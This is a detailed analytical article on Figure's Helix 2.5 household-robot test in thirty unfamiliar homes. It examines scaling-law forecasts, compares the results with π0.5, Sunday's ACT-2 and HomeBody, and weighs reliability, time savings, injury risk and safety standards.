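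The loss fell with every doubling of the data. Before the largest run, Figure forecast its loss from the three smaller runs alone. The forecast was off by 0.54% of the total fall in loss between one share of the data and eight. If the loss had fallen from 1.00 to 0.76, for example, the error would have been about 0.0013.

智东西 adds that Figure predicted the loss to four decimal places. This is harder to interpret than the percentage because it depends on the units of the loss. If the forecast was right to within 0.0001, the loss must have fallen by less than 0.02 over the whole experiment. That drop could be a third of the original loss or a tiny fraction of it.

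The reports say that the recordings used for the curve were held out of training, but not whether they came from the same rooms as the task data. If they did, the curve shows that more human video helps a model predict movements in familiar rooms, whereas recordings from other homes would make it a measure of generalization.

### What four points can show

Researchers often describe such curves with a power law that has a floor:

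L(D) = E + A / D^α

Here L is the loss and D is the amount of pretraining data. E is the floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited data, because operators don't move in exactly the same way each time and a network of fixed size can't represent everything in its training data. A is the part of the loss that more data can remove, measured at one share, and α determines how quickly that part shrinks as D grows.

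The formula has three unknowns, and Figure had three smaller runs. A curve like this can normally be made to pass exactly through three points, so only the fourth run would test whether the formula is right.

Because the data doubled each time, the formula makes each fall in loss a fixed fraction of the previous one. If the losses were 1.00, 0.90 and 0.82, the falls would be 0.10 and 0.08, so the second would be 80% of the first. The next fall would then be 0.064, for a predicted loss of 0.756 in the largest run. These numbers correspond to a floor of 0.50 and an α of about 0.32.

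Other formulas give different forecasts from the same three losses. The last column below covers 800 shares, 100 times the largest dataset in the experiment.

| Formula | Unknowns | Forecast for 8 shares | Forecast for 800 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | 3 | 0.756 | 0.56 |
| Power law without a floor | 2 | 0.741 | 0.38 |
| Equal fall with every doubling | 2 | 0.727 | 0.13 |

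In this example, the fourth run would easily distinguish the formulas, because the two power laws differ by 6% of the range at eight shares, more than ten times Figure's error. Figure's small error is therefore an achievement, provided the company chose its formula before it saw the result. But if the actual loss fell by only a few per cent over the experiment, all three formulas could give almost the same forecast for eight shares and still differ widely at 800.

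Which formula Figure used is unclear. 中财网's *Figure Helix 2.5突破零样本泛化 人形机器人量产拐点临近* (2026), a brief item on a Chinese finance site, cites investment research that describes the relation as a strict power law. It doesn't mention a floor or give any fitted values. Four data points could not establish a strict power law in any case. Readers could easily compare the formulas if Figure published the four losses.

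### Why a lower loss doesn't give a success rate

Figure predicted the loss. Koetsier describes this as the ability to "predict how much better their robots will get" before Figure invests in more computing power. A robot with a lower loss will probably do more chores successfully, but for several reasons the loss can't simply be converted into a success rate.

The loss is an average over thousands of small movements, most of which are easy. When a robot makes a bed, it spends much of its time walking or moving its arms without touching anything, but success may depend on the half second when its fingers close on the corner of the duvet. If a model gets better at predicting the walk but not the grip, its loss falls, but the robot drops the duvet just as often.

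The loss also doesn't measure how well the robot recovers from its own errors. On recorded data, the model makes every prediction from a position that the operator reached, whereas in a home it has to continue from wherever its last movement left it. If its hand drifts two centimetres to the left, the next camera image may look unlike anything in the recordings, so the next movement may be worse. A model that recovers well can therefore succeed more often than another with the same loss.

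Some predictions count as errors even though they would work. If the operator walked round the left side of the coffee table and the model predicts a route round the right, the loss goes up, although either route would get the toy to the basket.

Finally, the scoring rule makes the relation between loss and success rate very uneven. If there are 14 toys and the attempts are independent, raising the success rate per toy from 50% to 70% leaves the rate for the whole chore below 1%, while a further rise to 90% brings it to 23%. The loss could therefore fall steadily while the success rate for the chore stayed near zero for a long time and then climbed steeply. For the same reason, a success rate close to 100% can only improve slowly, however much the loss falls.

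Figure has reported success rates only for a model with no Index data and for Helix 2.5. Many curves fit those two points. If the four models in the scaling experiment had succeeded 45%, 50%, 54% and 56% of the time, the next doubling might add only about one percentage point. If their rates had been 14%, 28%, 42% and 56%, another doubling could raise the success rate to around 70%. Both examples assume that the largest of the four models performs like Helix 2.5, which Figure has not confirmed.

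Testing the four models on real beds would show which is closer to the truth. At 140 trials each, this would take 560 trials, fewer than the 840 Figure ran for Helix 2.5 and the from-scratch model. Until somebody does this, the scaling curve can't show how much more data the robot needs to reach 90%.

### Scaling results from other developers

Figure calls its curve the first scaling law for transfer from humans to humanoid robots, but it is not the first scaling law in robotics. In 2025 Generalist, another company that builds robot models, reported how performance depended on data, model size and computing power. 极客公园 describes Generalist as the main start-up before Figure to have made scaling central to how it presented itself.

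Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* gives the formula that Figure's coverage lacks. It is a power law without a floor:

L(D) = (Dc / D)^α

D is the number of recorded action sequences in the pretraining data, and Dc and α are constants fitted for each set of tasks. The loss is again the error in predicting the next movement after further training on the task. Generalist used the formula to forecast the loss after pretraining on a billion action sequences for handling clothes, which includes sorting, buttoning and hanging them in a real workplace. It also uses these forecasts to estimate how much more data a partner's task will need.

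Without a floor, the formula implies that enough data would remove the error entirely. This can't be exactly true, since two operators may button the same shirt differently, but the formula can still work well over the range Generalist measured. Figure and Generalist both found that more pretraining data lowers the loss in a regular way, but neither formula predicts how often a robot will drop a shirt.

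*Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, a report on a robot model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, provides some evidence that models with lower prediction error succeed more often on real robots. Error in predicting movements fell as Xiaomi increased the data and the size of the model. When Xiaomi tested the models on real robots in unseen environments, those with stronger pretraining succeeded more often. This makes it more likely that Figure's falling loss also reflects a more capable robot. But the relation between loss and success depends on the task and the robot, so the success rates missing from Figure's experiment can't be inferred from Xiaomi's results.

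Lin and colleagues also found an approximate power law, but in the variety of environments and objects. For Index, it therefore matters what the eightfold increase in data contained. Eight times as many hours from eight times as many homes would be much more varied than eight times as many hours from the same people. Figure could separate the effect of variety from that of quantity by training one model on 100,000 hours from 1,000 homes and another on 100,000 hours from 10,000 homes. If the second model did much better, Figure should spend its money on recruiting new contributors rather than on paying existing ones to record more.

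### The $3.5 billion commitment

Figure is already spending heavily on the assumption that the curve will continue. Its agreement with the cloud company Nscale, announced in early September 2026, is worth at least $3.5 billion, about three and a half times the roughly $1 billion Figure raised in its latest funding round. According to 爱范儿, the two companies want to expand the agreement to more than $6 billion and up to 100,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. The first machines should start running in Bastrop, Texas, in the second half of 2027. Nscale has also bought a stake in Figure, so it shares the financial risk.

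Figure also aims to make its data collection 100 times larger with the billion dollars it promised in August. That would take between six and seven more doublings of the data. The scaling experiment covered three, so Figure is relying on the curve to hold for more than twice as many doublings as it measured.

Much of the new computing power will probably go into larger models, since a network of fixed size can absorb only so much data. Figure's experiment didn't test the effect of model size, as 腾讯科技 notes, because all four models were equally large. Generalist and Xiaomi both reported gains from larger models. Their results make Figure's plan reasonable, but they don't show how large the gains will be for a humanoid that learned from video of people.

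The Rundown AI warns that the agreement exposes Figure to a large financial risk long before anyone knows how much a robot's general abilities will improve with more training. But the delay until 2027 gives Figure time to reduce that uncertainty. It could train a model twice as large on the same eight shares of Index, then test it in the 30 homes alongside the original four. This would cost a small fraction of $3.5 billion.

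## Tests of other household robots

Figure calls the thirty-home test the first demonstration, at this scale, of a humanoid generalizing whole-body behaviour zero-shot. 智东西 repeats this claim and adds a broader one, that Helix 2.5 is the first model to do complex tasks autonomously in homes with objects it had never encountered. The broader claim is wrong unless it is limited to humanoids, because two other companies had already reported wheeled robots doing chores in unfamiliar homes.

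### π0.5 in new kitchens and bedrooms

In April 2025, seventeen months before Figure's test, Physical Intelligence tested wheeled robots with arms in three real homes that were not in their training data. The company asked the robots to put away dishes, make a bed or clear a bedroom floor. Figure's test covered thirty homes.

The robots ran π0.5, a vision-language-action model. Given the instruction "clean the bedroom", the model first generates a short subtask in words, such as "pick up the pillow", and then produces the next second of movement as a series of 50 joint commands. People therefore chose the robot's chore by giving it an instruction, whereas Figure's staff chose the chore by loading a checkpoint. People could also give π0.5 more detailed commands, down to which object to pick up.

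Physical Intelligence trained the model on a mixture of sources:

- about 400 hours of work by the same type of mobile robot
- recordings from stationary robots that the company had placed in many other homes
- recordings from other types of robot, many of them in less varied surroundings
- images and text from the web, with tasks such as writing captions and locating objects
- examples in which a person talked the robot through a chore step by step

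The list contains no recordings of people doing chores themselves, which were Helix 2.5's only pretraining data.

The company trained versions of the model without some of the sources to find out what each one contributed. It reports success rates that it labels in-distribution and separate rates for unfamiliar kinds of object, which the robot had to move into a drawer when asked.

| Training data | In-distribution success | Success with unfamiliar objects |
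|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without other types of robot | 67% | 49% |
| Without stationary robots in other homes | 57% | 31% |

The drawer test was probably the easier of the two, since the full model did better on it despite the unfamiliar objects. Removing the web data made almost no difference in the first test but lowered the score by 20 points in the second, where the robot had to know which object a word referred to. Figure's test was unlikely to expose such a weakness in Helix 2.5, because the robot had to collect every toy rather than choose one by name.

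In Physical Intelligence's results, recordings from stationary robots in other homes made a much bigger difference for unfamiliar objects than web data did, although the company describes web data in a caption as making the biggest difference. Success fell by 63 points without the recordings, which showed many different kitchens and bedrooms.

### A hundred training locations

The company also varied the number of locations in the mobile robot's training data, and it trained a comparison model whose data included the test location. π0.5 improved steadily as the number of locations grew, and with about 100 it performed nearly as well as the comparison model.

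By that point, the robot did only slightly worse in an unfamiliar home than in one it had trained in. Most of its remaining errors would have happened in either, so collecting data from each customer's house would have helped little. Figure has no equivalent result for Helix 2.5. The closest is its comparison of Helix 2.5 with a Helix 02 policy trained on site, but the two models differed in many other ways.

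A well-funded company could collect data in 100 locations. But that data was enough only when combined with the rest of the training mixture, which already included recordings from many other homes. The result doesn't show that 100 bedrooms would be enough for a model that starts from random weights.

### Partial credit

Physical Intelligence averaged its success rates over subtasks. If the robot put eight of ten objects where they belonged, it scored 80%, but Figure would have counted the whole trial as a failure.

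The 83% for π0.5 therefore does not mean that it outperformed Helix 2.5, which scored 56%. A robot that handled each item correctly 83% of the time, independently of the others, would finish a four-item chore 47% of the time and collect all of 14 toys only 7% of the time. The 7% is close to the 5% that Figure's from-scratch model achieved with toys. π0.5 itself might do better or worse, because its subtasks were different and its errors may have clustered in a few bad runs.

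Partial credit let Physical Intelligence see differences between the weaker versions of its model, several of which might have scored close to zero under Figure's rule. But the company's post gives percentages without the number of trials, so the margin of error is unknown.

The company has since reported that a successor follows a wider range of instructions in unseen environments, including work with kitchen appliances. It also describes transferring laundry folding to a type of robot for which it had no examples of that task. Here "zero-shot" refers to new hardware, which Figure did not test.

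### ACT-2 and the laundry

Sunday Robotics ran many more trials of a single chore. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026), published two months before Figure's test, reports that its robot Memo folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1%) in homes it had never seen. Memo has two arms and a telescoping spine on a wheeled base, according to *Sunday declares laundry “solved”* (2026) from humanoid.guide, a site that covers the humanoid industry.

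There were nine types of garment, including T-shirts, shorts, leggings and blouses. Sunday excluded socks and underwear because people usually pair or sort them instead of folding them. The clothes started crumpled, either in a pile on the bed or in a basket on the bed or the floor. Memo worked from either side of the bed or from its foot. The same version of the model did all the folding.

Sunday set its grading rules in advance. One person graded each attempt, a second reviewed the grade, and a review lead settled any disagreement. Figure has disclosed less about who judged its towels. But humanoid.guide calls Sunday's result "self-graded homework" because Sunday employed or chose everyone involved and selected the homes.

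Of the seven failures, three involved T-shirts, two leggings, one a pair of pants and one a blouse. T-shirts made up 40% of the attempts and blouses only 2%. Blouses had the lowest success rate, with 18 of 19 folded (95% interval 75% to 99%), so the overall rate is not a reliable guide for a household with many blouses.

For all garments together, the 95% interval is 98.2% to 99.6% if the attempts are independent. Sunday's "±0.3%" is a standard error, so it looks narrower than the intervals given above for Figure's results.

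Sunday hasn't stated how many homes it used, which is the most important omission. Memo must have done well in nearly all of them, because it failed only seven times. If there were ten homes with equal numbers of attempts, and all seven failures happened in one, the robot would still have succeeded there 91% of the time. The number of homes matters more for predicting how Memo would perform in homes that Sunday did not visit. If Memo succeeded in five randomly chosen homes, as many as 45% of all homes could still be unsuitable, while success in 50 would reduce that limit to about 6%.

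### One garment and four towels

The 99.1% can't be set directly against Figure's results, as 极客公园 warned, because Sunday counted single garments and Figure counted sets of four towels.

The different units explain only a small part of the gap, however. Memo failed with one garment in 112, so if its attempts were independent, it would fold four garments in a row 96% of the time, compared with 62% for Figure's four towels. Figure's result implies a success rate of about 89% per towel, and the rate cannot be higher than 91%.

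Time limits could explain more of the difference. Figure allowed three minutes per towel, whereas Sunday reports no limit and counted every retry as part of the same attempt. Memo's median time was 2 minutes 13 seconds, but the slowest tenth of its successful folds took more than 3 minutes 14 seconds. Under a strict three-minute limit for each garment, its success rate would have been between 74% and 89%. With a shared limit of 12 minutes for four garments, most of the slow folds would have passed, because the average was 2 minutes 19 seconds. It is unclear which kind of limit Figure used.

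The robots also folded different items. Sunday's robot probably had the harder task, because a T-shirt has sleeves to tuck in, while a towel is a rectangle. Its median time ranged from 1 minute 14 seconds for shorts to 2 minutes 44 seconds for thin long-sleeved tops. The test covered nine types of garment but no towels, although Sunday also released a video of Memo folding a large one.

Figure's robot had the harder job with the rest of its body because it had to balance and move the folded towels to a basket, whereas Memo stood on wheels and added each garment to a stack within reach.

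The companies may also have accepted folds of different quality. Sunday gave each successful fold five stars and took one off for each type of flaw, such as edges more than two inches (five centimetres) out of line. It published the distribution:

| Standard for a success | Share of the 785 attempts |
|---|---|
| Folded and stacked | 99% |
| At most one type of flaw | 97% |
| No flaws | 73% |

Readers can therefore apply their own standard to Memo's laundry, but not to Figure's towels.

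The two tests suggest that Memo folds more reliably than Figure's robot, but they don't show how much of the difference comes from the model, the body or the test rules. A direct comparison would need both robots to fold the same four towels in the same homes, with the same time limit and graders. Sunday would also have to test more chores. It has shown Memo vacuuming and organizing toys, but has not yet measured either to the standard it set for laundry.

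### What Memo had seen in training

Like Helix 2.5, ACT-2 had been trained on the chore but was new to the homes. Sunday pretrained the model on recordings of people wearing gloves with sensors. According to humanoid.guide, the company had sent the gloves, which cost about $200 each, to more than 2,000 paid contributors in some 500 homes. A glove can record what the hand does even when cloth hides it from a camera. Sunday then trained the model further on its own robots, adding examples of the cases in which they failed until they succeeded.

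Sunday says it used no data from the test homes, or from the garments in them, for this further training or for choosing the final model. This statement doesn't cover pretraining, so one of the 500 glove homes could in principle have been a test home. It also applies only to the individual garments in the test homes, so the training data could have included another copy of the same T-shirt. Figure, by contrast, checked its test objects for overlap with the task data.

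Unlike Figure, Sunday tested its models both in the environments where it had collected the further training data and in unfamiliar ones. It based each rate on 50 attempts.

| Share of the pretraining data used | Success in familiar environments | Success in unfamiliar environments |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 14% |
| 12% | 100% | 90% |
| 25% | 100% | 92% |
| 50% | 100% | 96% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

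Without pretraining, the model could fold clothes well in familiar environments but hardly at all elsewhere. Pretraining added only four points in familiar environments but 86 in unfamiliar ones. Figure's from-scratch model may also have failed because the homes were unfamiliar, but it may have struggled in familiar rooms too, since Figure's chores are longer and its robot has to balance.

Most of the benefit came from the first eighth of the data. After that, the success rate was too close to 100% to improve much. Fifty attempts are also too few to distinguish well between the later models, since even 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 93%.

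### Loss and success on a real robot

Sunday also measured how validation loss (the prediction error on data held out of training) relates to performance on real robots, which Figure's scaling experiment did not. It trained models on different amounts of pretraining data, recorded their validation loss, and then used them to control real robots folding clothes. Some of the smaller datasets were uniform samples of the full one, while others contained only high-quality recordings.

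| Pretraining data | Validation loss | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One eighth, uniform sample | 0.0738 | 44% |
| One half, uniform sample | 0.0682 | 64% |
| One eighth, high quality | 0.0700 | 76% |
| One quarter, high quality | 0.0682 | 88% |
| All | 0.0653 | 99% |

Within each kind of sample, success rose almost in a straight line as the loss fell. This supports Figure's assumption that a lower loss leads to a better robot. Even a small drop in loss can matter, since a 7% fall, from 0.0700 to 0.0653, cut the robot's failures from one garment in four to one in a hundred.

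But two of the models had the same loss of 0.0682 and succeeded 64% and 88% of the time, so even an accurate forecast of the loss would have missed this difference. The amount of data is also a poor guide to performance, because an eighth of the data, selected for quality, produced a better robot than half of the data, sampled uniformly. For Figure, how it filters Index could therefore matter as much as how quickly people upload videos.

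The success rates for an eighth of the data are lower here than the 90% in the previous table, so Sunday presumably used a different test or training procedure. This difference doesn't affect the comparison between models with the same loss.

### A humanoid in an unfamiliar kitchen

In *HomeBody*, a Stanford and Caltech project from the same month as Figure's test, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) also had a humanoid, a Unitree G1, tidy a kitchen that was new to it. The robot gathered coffee bags and threw away cartons of spoiled milk and juice. In a second task, someone asked for medicine without saying where it was, and the robot fetched it from a place that was out of view at the start.

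HomeBody works differently from Helix 2.5. A general-purpose vision-language model, GPT Astra, chooses each next step and calls on ready-made skills such as walking to a place, picking something up or opening a drawer. The system stores images of what the robot has seen, so the model can send it back to an object that is no longer in view. The model receives the result of each action and can change its plan if a grasp fails.

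Huh and colleagues did no extra training for the kitchen and trained no new policy for the two tasks. Their robot also had to work out from a conversational request which objects to keep and which to throw away, so the project made more use of instructions than Figure's test did. It is evidence that a robot can do such tasks without extra training, but it covers only two tasks in one kitchen and reports no success rate, so it can't yet be compared with Figure's 420 counted trials.

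### What each part of Figure's claim excludes

The term "zero-shot" also fits π0.5 and ACT-2, which both worked in new homes without further training there, but not Helix 02, which trained on data from the place where it worked. Adcock's statement that Figure's robot works "with its whole body, on its own" doesn't distinguish it from Memo, which Sunday also describes as autonomous. Sunday uses the term "whole-body manipulation" for the way Memo moves about, changes its height and leans over the bed.

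The word "humanoid" excludes both companies. The distinction matters technically because a robot on legs has to balance while it works. But none of the three chores in Figure's test required a humanoid. π0.5 had made beds from a wheeled base, and someone who wants towels folded may not care whether the robot has legs.

"At this scale" then excludes smaller tests of humanoids, such as the Stanford project's. Thirty is the largest number of unfamiliar homes any of these developers has stated. Sunday's test included more attempts, although each was much shorter.

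These tests therefore don't contradict the narrow claim, which describes a new combination of things that others had already done separately or on a smaller scale, not who does the chores best. Sunday had made a similar claim in July, when it announced 99% success, "fully autonomous in unseen homes for the first time in history". That claim also needs its qualifiers, because π0.5 had worked in unseen homes more than a year earlier, though without such a high success rate. Sunday itself had already claimed in *ACT-1* (2025) that an earlier model could generalize to new environments.

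Three weeks after the test, Fox said Figure's next steps were to add data and computing power, increase production of Figure 03 and work on a successor, Figure 04. He did not mention a second round of home trials. Sunday planned to place its robot, Memo, with selected families in late 2026. If Sunday also reports the failures, the trial could show how well Memo handles laundry and bedrooms that the company did not choose.

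### The three tests side by side

Sunday proposes that developers state three things with every success rate: how well the robot performed, over what range of homes and objects, and how much extra data or adjustment each new home required. Helix 2.5, π0.5 and ACT-2 needed no extra data or adjustment in new homes. The table compares them on the other two, and its final column marks what can't be compared.

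| | Helix 2.5 | π0.5 | ACT-2 | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot body | Humanoid on legs | Arms on a wheeled base | Two arms on a wheeled base | Yes |
| Unseen homes | 30 | 3 | Not stated | Helix 2.5 and π0.5 only |
| Chores | Tidying toys, folding towels, making a bed | Putting away dishes, making a bed, clearing a bedroom floor | Folding clothes | Partly, but π0.5 has no separate rate for beds |
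| Trials | 420 whole chores | Not stated | 785 single garments | No |
| Scoring rule | Every item finished within the time limits | Average share of subtasks completed | One garment folded and stacked | No |
| Result | 56% | 83%, or 94% for moving unfamiliar objects | 99.1% | No |

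## Generalization, reliability and usefulness: the dispute

Within three days of Figure's announcement, two rival developers publicly criticised its interpretation of the test. They disagreed with Figure about what 237 successes in 420 trials prove when the robot still fails so often, though neither disputed the count.

### Figure's case

Figure defines generalization by where the robot works. Adcock opened his thread by calling it the "holy grail" of robotics and describing it as "doing work in unseen places". By this definition, every chore the robot completed in the 30 homes counts as generalization, regardless of how many others it failed.

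According to 腾讯科技, Figure presents Helix 2.5 as the first evidence that a robot can learn whole-body skills from people's experience and use them in new settings without learning them from scratch at each site. Figure also says it has not solved general-purpose humanoids.

Figure expects more data to improve Helix further. Three weeks before the test, under the heading "Generalization is a Data Problem", the company wrote that Helix gets more capable "the same way every learned system does: with data". If that is right, most of the 183 failures come from too little data, too small a model and too little computing power. According to 爱范儿, Adcock regards data and computing power as the main obstacles to putting a humanoid in every home.

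### Zhao's case

Tony Zhao, co-founder and chief executive of Sunday Robotics, was one of the main developers of ALOHA, a low-cost set of robot arms for recording demonstrations, and ACT, a method of learning from them. 极客公园 reports that Zhao responded to Figure's results by writing that useful work takes both generalization and reliability. He pointed out that even with 237 successes, the robot fails nearly half the time. A home may contain fragile objects, children and pets, so an owner may not be able to leave a robot alone if it only sometimes finishes a chore.

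Sunday had made a similar argument two months before Figure's test. Its post on ACT-2 compared robot demonstrations to the Wright brothers' first flight, which lasted twelve seconds and proved powered flight possible decades before it became safe and commonplace. Figure could accept the comparison, because a first flight is still an achievement. Zhao's objection counts against any suggestion that the robot is ready to work for customers, but it doesn't refute the claim that skills carried over to new homes.

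Zhao also has a commercial interest in emphasising reliability. Sunday's robot, Memo, is meant for the same households and had folded 99.1% of single garments successfully. Figure emphasises generalization, where its own test looks stronger. It measured three chores in 30 homes, while Sunday measured one chore in an unstated number of homes.

### Ensslen's case

Nikolai Ensslen co-founded and formerly ran Synapticon, which makes motion-control technology for robots, and now develops a competing humanoid system. According to 极客公园, he praised Figure for publishing its success rates, then argued that those rates are evidence that imitation learning does not generalize. In his view, generalizing means working every time in a new place. Helix 2.5 failed 44% of its trials, so he concluded that it had not generalized at all.

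This is an unusually strict definition. Physical Intelligence, another competitor, had defined generalization in 2025 as the ability to work out how to do even a simple task correctly in a new setting or with new objects. That definition sets no minimum success rate. By Ensslen's standard, Memo hasn't generalized either, because it failed with one garment in 112. People would also fall short of it, since they occasionally make mistakes such as dropping a plate in a friend's kitchen.

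极客公园 connects the harsher standard to GPT-6, which has changed what some people in the field expect. A general model like GPT-6 can work out an unfamiliar goal from context, try something, and correct itself after seeing the result. A traditional vision-language-action model learns which movements go with which images, so in a situation its training didn't cover, it may keep repeating a failed movement. Figure could test Helix 2.5 for this weakness by counting the failed trials in which the robot repeated the same movement until time ran out.

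Figure considers error recovery an important effect of Index pretraining, according to 腾讯科技. To support this claim, Figure would need to compare how often Helix 2.5 and the from-scratch model recovered from similar mistakes, but the detailed reports contain no such comparison.

Independent researchers appear to have published little about the test itself. *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #6*, an outside newsletter from two months earlier, describes Figure, Sunday, Physical Intelligence and several others as research laboratories whose products aren't ready for the market. It also says that today's leader is a poor guide to the eventual winner. If so, neither Figure's 56% nor Sunday's 99.1% is a strong reason to expect the company that reported it to win.

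### The generalization gap

Ensslen's argument depends on a number that Figure has not published. The generalization gap measures how much a robot's performance suffers when it moves to a new home:

generalization gap = success rate in familiar homes − success rate in new homes

"Familiar" here means the places where Figure collected its task data. Figure has reported a success rate only for new homes. An example with two hypothetical robots shows why this isn't enough.

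| | Familiar homes | New homes | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 96% | 56% | 40 points |
| Robot B | 56% | 56% | 0 points |

Two robots could get the same result in Figure's test for different reasons. Robot A has nearly mastered the chores in familiar homes but does much worse in new ones. Robot B is equally bad at them in every home, perhaps because its fingers slip off the duvet. Only Robot A has a problem with generalization. The 44% failure rate therefore shows that Helix 2.5 is unreliable, but Ensslen's conclusion doesn't follow from it.

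His conclusion about imitation learning in general is weaker still. The from-scratch model also learned by imitation, and it completed only 8% of its trials in the same homes. The results of imitation evidently depend a great deal on what the robot has to imitate. ACT-2, which also learned from recordings of people, folded almost every garment in homes it had never seen. That is hard to reconcile with the general claim that imitation learning doesn't generalize, though it doesn't show that imitation is enough for making beds.

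Helix 2.5 may be closer to Robot B, though the evidence is weak. Figure reported that Helix 2.5 succeeded about as often in new homes as a Helix 02 policy did at the site where that policy was trained. This suggests that the chore may be difficult anywhere. But Helix 2.5 is a different model and might do much better than Helix 02 in a familiar room.

Figure could measure the gap by running the same checkpoints in the places where it collected the task data, again with unfamiliar toys, towels and bedding. Even 40 such trials would distinguish Robot A from Robot B, since the margin of error on the gap would be about 16 points. A fairer experiment would choose ten of 20 homes at random for data collection, then test the robot in all 20. Otherwise, the training rooms might be spacious and the rented test homes cramped, and Figure could mistake the effect of tight spaces for poor generalization.

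The gap also depends on the length of the chore. Suppose the robot collects each toy 98% of the time in familiar homes and 94% of the time in new ones. With 14 toys and independent attempts, it would finish 75% of the familiar rooms and 42% of the new ones. A four-point drop in success per toy would produce a 33-point gap in rooms finished. Developers should report success rates for both toys and rooms, because the room rates alone could make a small loss of skill look like a large one.

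### Ten chores in one household

Engineers would try to fix Robot A and Robot B differently, but either robot leaves the household with an unmade bed.

Suppose a household gives the robot ten chores a week, in the same mix as Figure's test. At a 56% success rate, it would finish an average of 5.6 chores a week, and between four and seven in about four weeks out of five. It would complete all ten roughly once every six years. These figures hold only if the chores succeed or fail independently, so the robot could do much worse in a home with a particularly awkward bedroom.

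How much time this saves depends on how much work the owner still has to do. Suppose each chore takes a person two minutes, for a total of 20 minutes a week. With the robot, the owner spends half a minute starting each chore and half a minute checking the result, then redoes every failed chore from the beginning.

| Robot's success rate | Starting and inspecting | Redoing failed chores | Time saved per week |
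|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 10 minutes | 8.8 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| 80% | 10 minutes | 4 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 90% | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 0.2 minutes | 9.8 minutes |

At a 56% success rate, the robot is almost useless under these assumptions. But many failed chores may need only a small correction, such as picking up one toy. If each correction took half a minute, the same robot would save 7.8 minutes a week, nearly as much as a robot with a 90% success rate whose failed chores had to be completely redone. Without a count of near misses, readers can't tell from Figure's success rate which situation applies.

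Failures would also be easier to tolerate if the chores were longer. If each of the ten chores took a person 20 minutes, even the robot with a 56% success rate would save 102 of the 200 minutes, assuming the person redid every failed chore in full. A person can make a bed or fold four towels quickly, so the robot can save little time on those chores.

When reliability is above 90%, the owner spends far more time starting and inspecting chores than redoing them. Further improvement is then valuable mainly because it lets the owner stop checking. Someone who trusts the robot can leave for work and expect the bed to be made by evening.

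The calculation assumes that nobody has to watch the robot, but staff watched for danger throughout Figure's test. In the video that 智东西 describes, the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels. An owner who had to stand beside it would lose far more time than folding the towels by hand would take. If the robot could safely work alone, its slowness would matter much less, since Figure 03 can run for five hours, according to Fox. The robot would also need to cope with the room as it is, because, as 爱范儿 points out, people don't buy a household robot to tidy up for it first.

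The robot could also retry a failed chore. If each attempt had an independent 56% chance of success, it would succeed within two attempts 81% of the time and within three attempts 91% of the time. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because a toy that was out of reach the first time may still be out of reach. The robot would also have to recognise that it had failed.

Another solution is for a person to take over remotely. 爱范儿 reports that the company 1X sells its Neo robot for $20,000 but relies on remote operators with virtual-reality equipment for almost anything complicated, such as loading a dishwasher or folding a sweater. This could give a household reliable results before the robot is reliable. But someone has to pay the operator, who can also see inside the home. If an operator took over whenever Helix 2.5 failed, 44% of the chores would need one.

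SemiAnalysis' *robotics levels of autonomy*, a classification by industry analysts, also puts reliability first. Once a robot has proved reliable, the question becomes whether it does enough work to justify its cost. The analysts' reason, that a robot often can't undo its actions, applies to homes too.

### When a failure hurts someone

If the robot leaves a toy on the floor, the owner loses a few seconds picking it up. A broken glass is worse, and an injury can outweigh years of saved time.

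At $30 an hour, a two-minute chore is worth $1. Suppose an average injury costs $10,000 in treatment and lost work. If the robot injured someone once in 1,000 chores, the expected cost would be $10 per chore, ten times the value of the work, so a robot that avoids injury 99.9% of the time would not be worth buying. To reduce the expected cost to ten cents, it could injure someone at most once in 100,000 chores. This estimate leaves out pain and fear, and few parents would accept an injury to a child in exchange for housework.

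Demonstrating such a low rate would take about 300,000 independent chores without an injury, over 700 times the number of Helix 2.5 trials. Figure may already have enough robots to do this. According to 极客公园, the company claims to have built more than 350 Figure 03 robots. If each did ten chores a day, the fleet would reach 300,000 in less than three months. But the chores would have to take place around people, or in a convincing substitute for a busy home, because a perfect record in an empty test flat would not show whether the robots are safe around toddlers.

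Falls are probably the most important hazard specific to a humanoid. If the centre of mass of a 61-kilogram robot is 90 centimetres above the floor, a fall can release roughly 500 joules, more than ten times the robot's kinetic energy at top walking speed. Soft coverings protect people from pinches and light bumps, but they can't absorb most of the energy of a fall onto somebody's legs.

### What safety standards require

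ISO 13482, an international standard from 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile robots that fetch and handle objects for people. It requires manufacturers to identify hazards such as instability and collisions, remove those they can through design, add protection against the rest and warn users about any remaining risks.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 contains more detailed rules for robots that share a workspace with people, including limits on the force and pressure of contact. It applies to industrial robots and excludes household products such as home humanoids, but it still provides a useful way to measure whether a robot's arm could injure someone.

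Neither approach solves the problem of stopping a robot that has to balance. A factory arm that comes too close to a worker can stop, and it usually stays in place if its power is cut. A humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person the shutdown was meant to protect. In 2025 an ISO working group was therefore drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that actively keep themselves stable. The engineers' association IEEE's Humanoid Study Group also called that year for standards on stability and on how humanoids interact with people. The ISO draft dealt with workplaces, where an employer can train staff and mark off areas of the floor, precautions that a family can't be expected to take at home.

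These standards set no minimum success rate for chores, and a robot that folds 99% of towels could still fall on someone. For a safety assessment, Figure would have to report falls, contact forces and how the robot comes to a stop. The detailed reports on the thirty-home test don't mention any safety standard that Figure applied. The rule that a safety intervention fails the trial only affects scoring.

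### Steady improvement or a plateau

极客公园 describes two possible outcomes as Index grows. The 56% could rise steadily to 80%, 90% or more, which would make Helix 2.5 the starting point for a successful way of training robots, or it could stay near half, which would support the critics. A plateau would damage Figure more than Zhao, whose own robot also learned from recordings of people.

Figure's forecast has some support. The action-prediction loss fell with each doubling of the Index data, and all-or-nothing scoring turns small gains per item into large gains per chore. But more videos of people can't fix every weakness. They may not help a robot whose fingers lack grip, for example, and they rarely show people recovering from the kinds of mistakes a humanoid makes.

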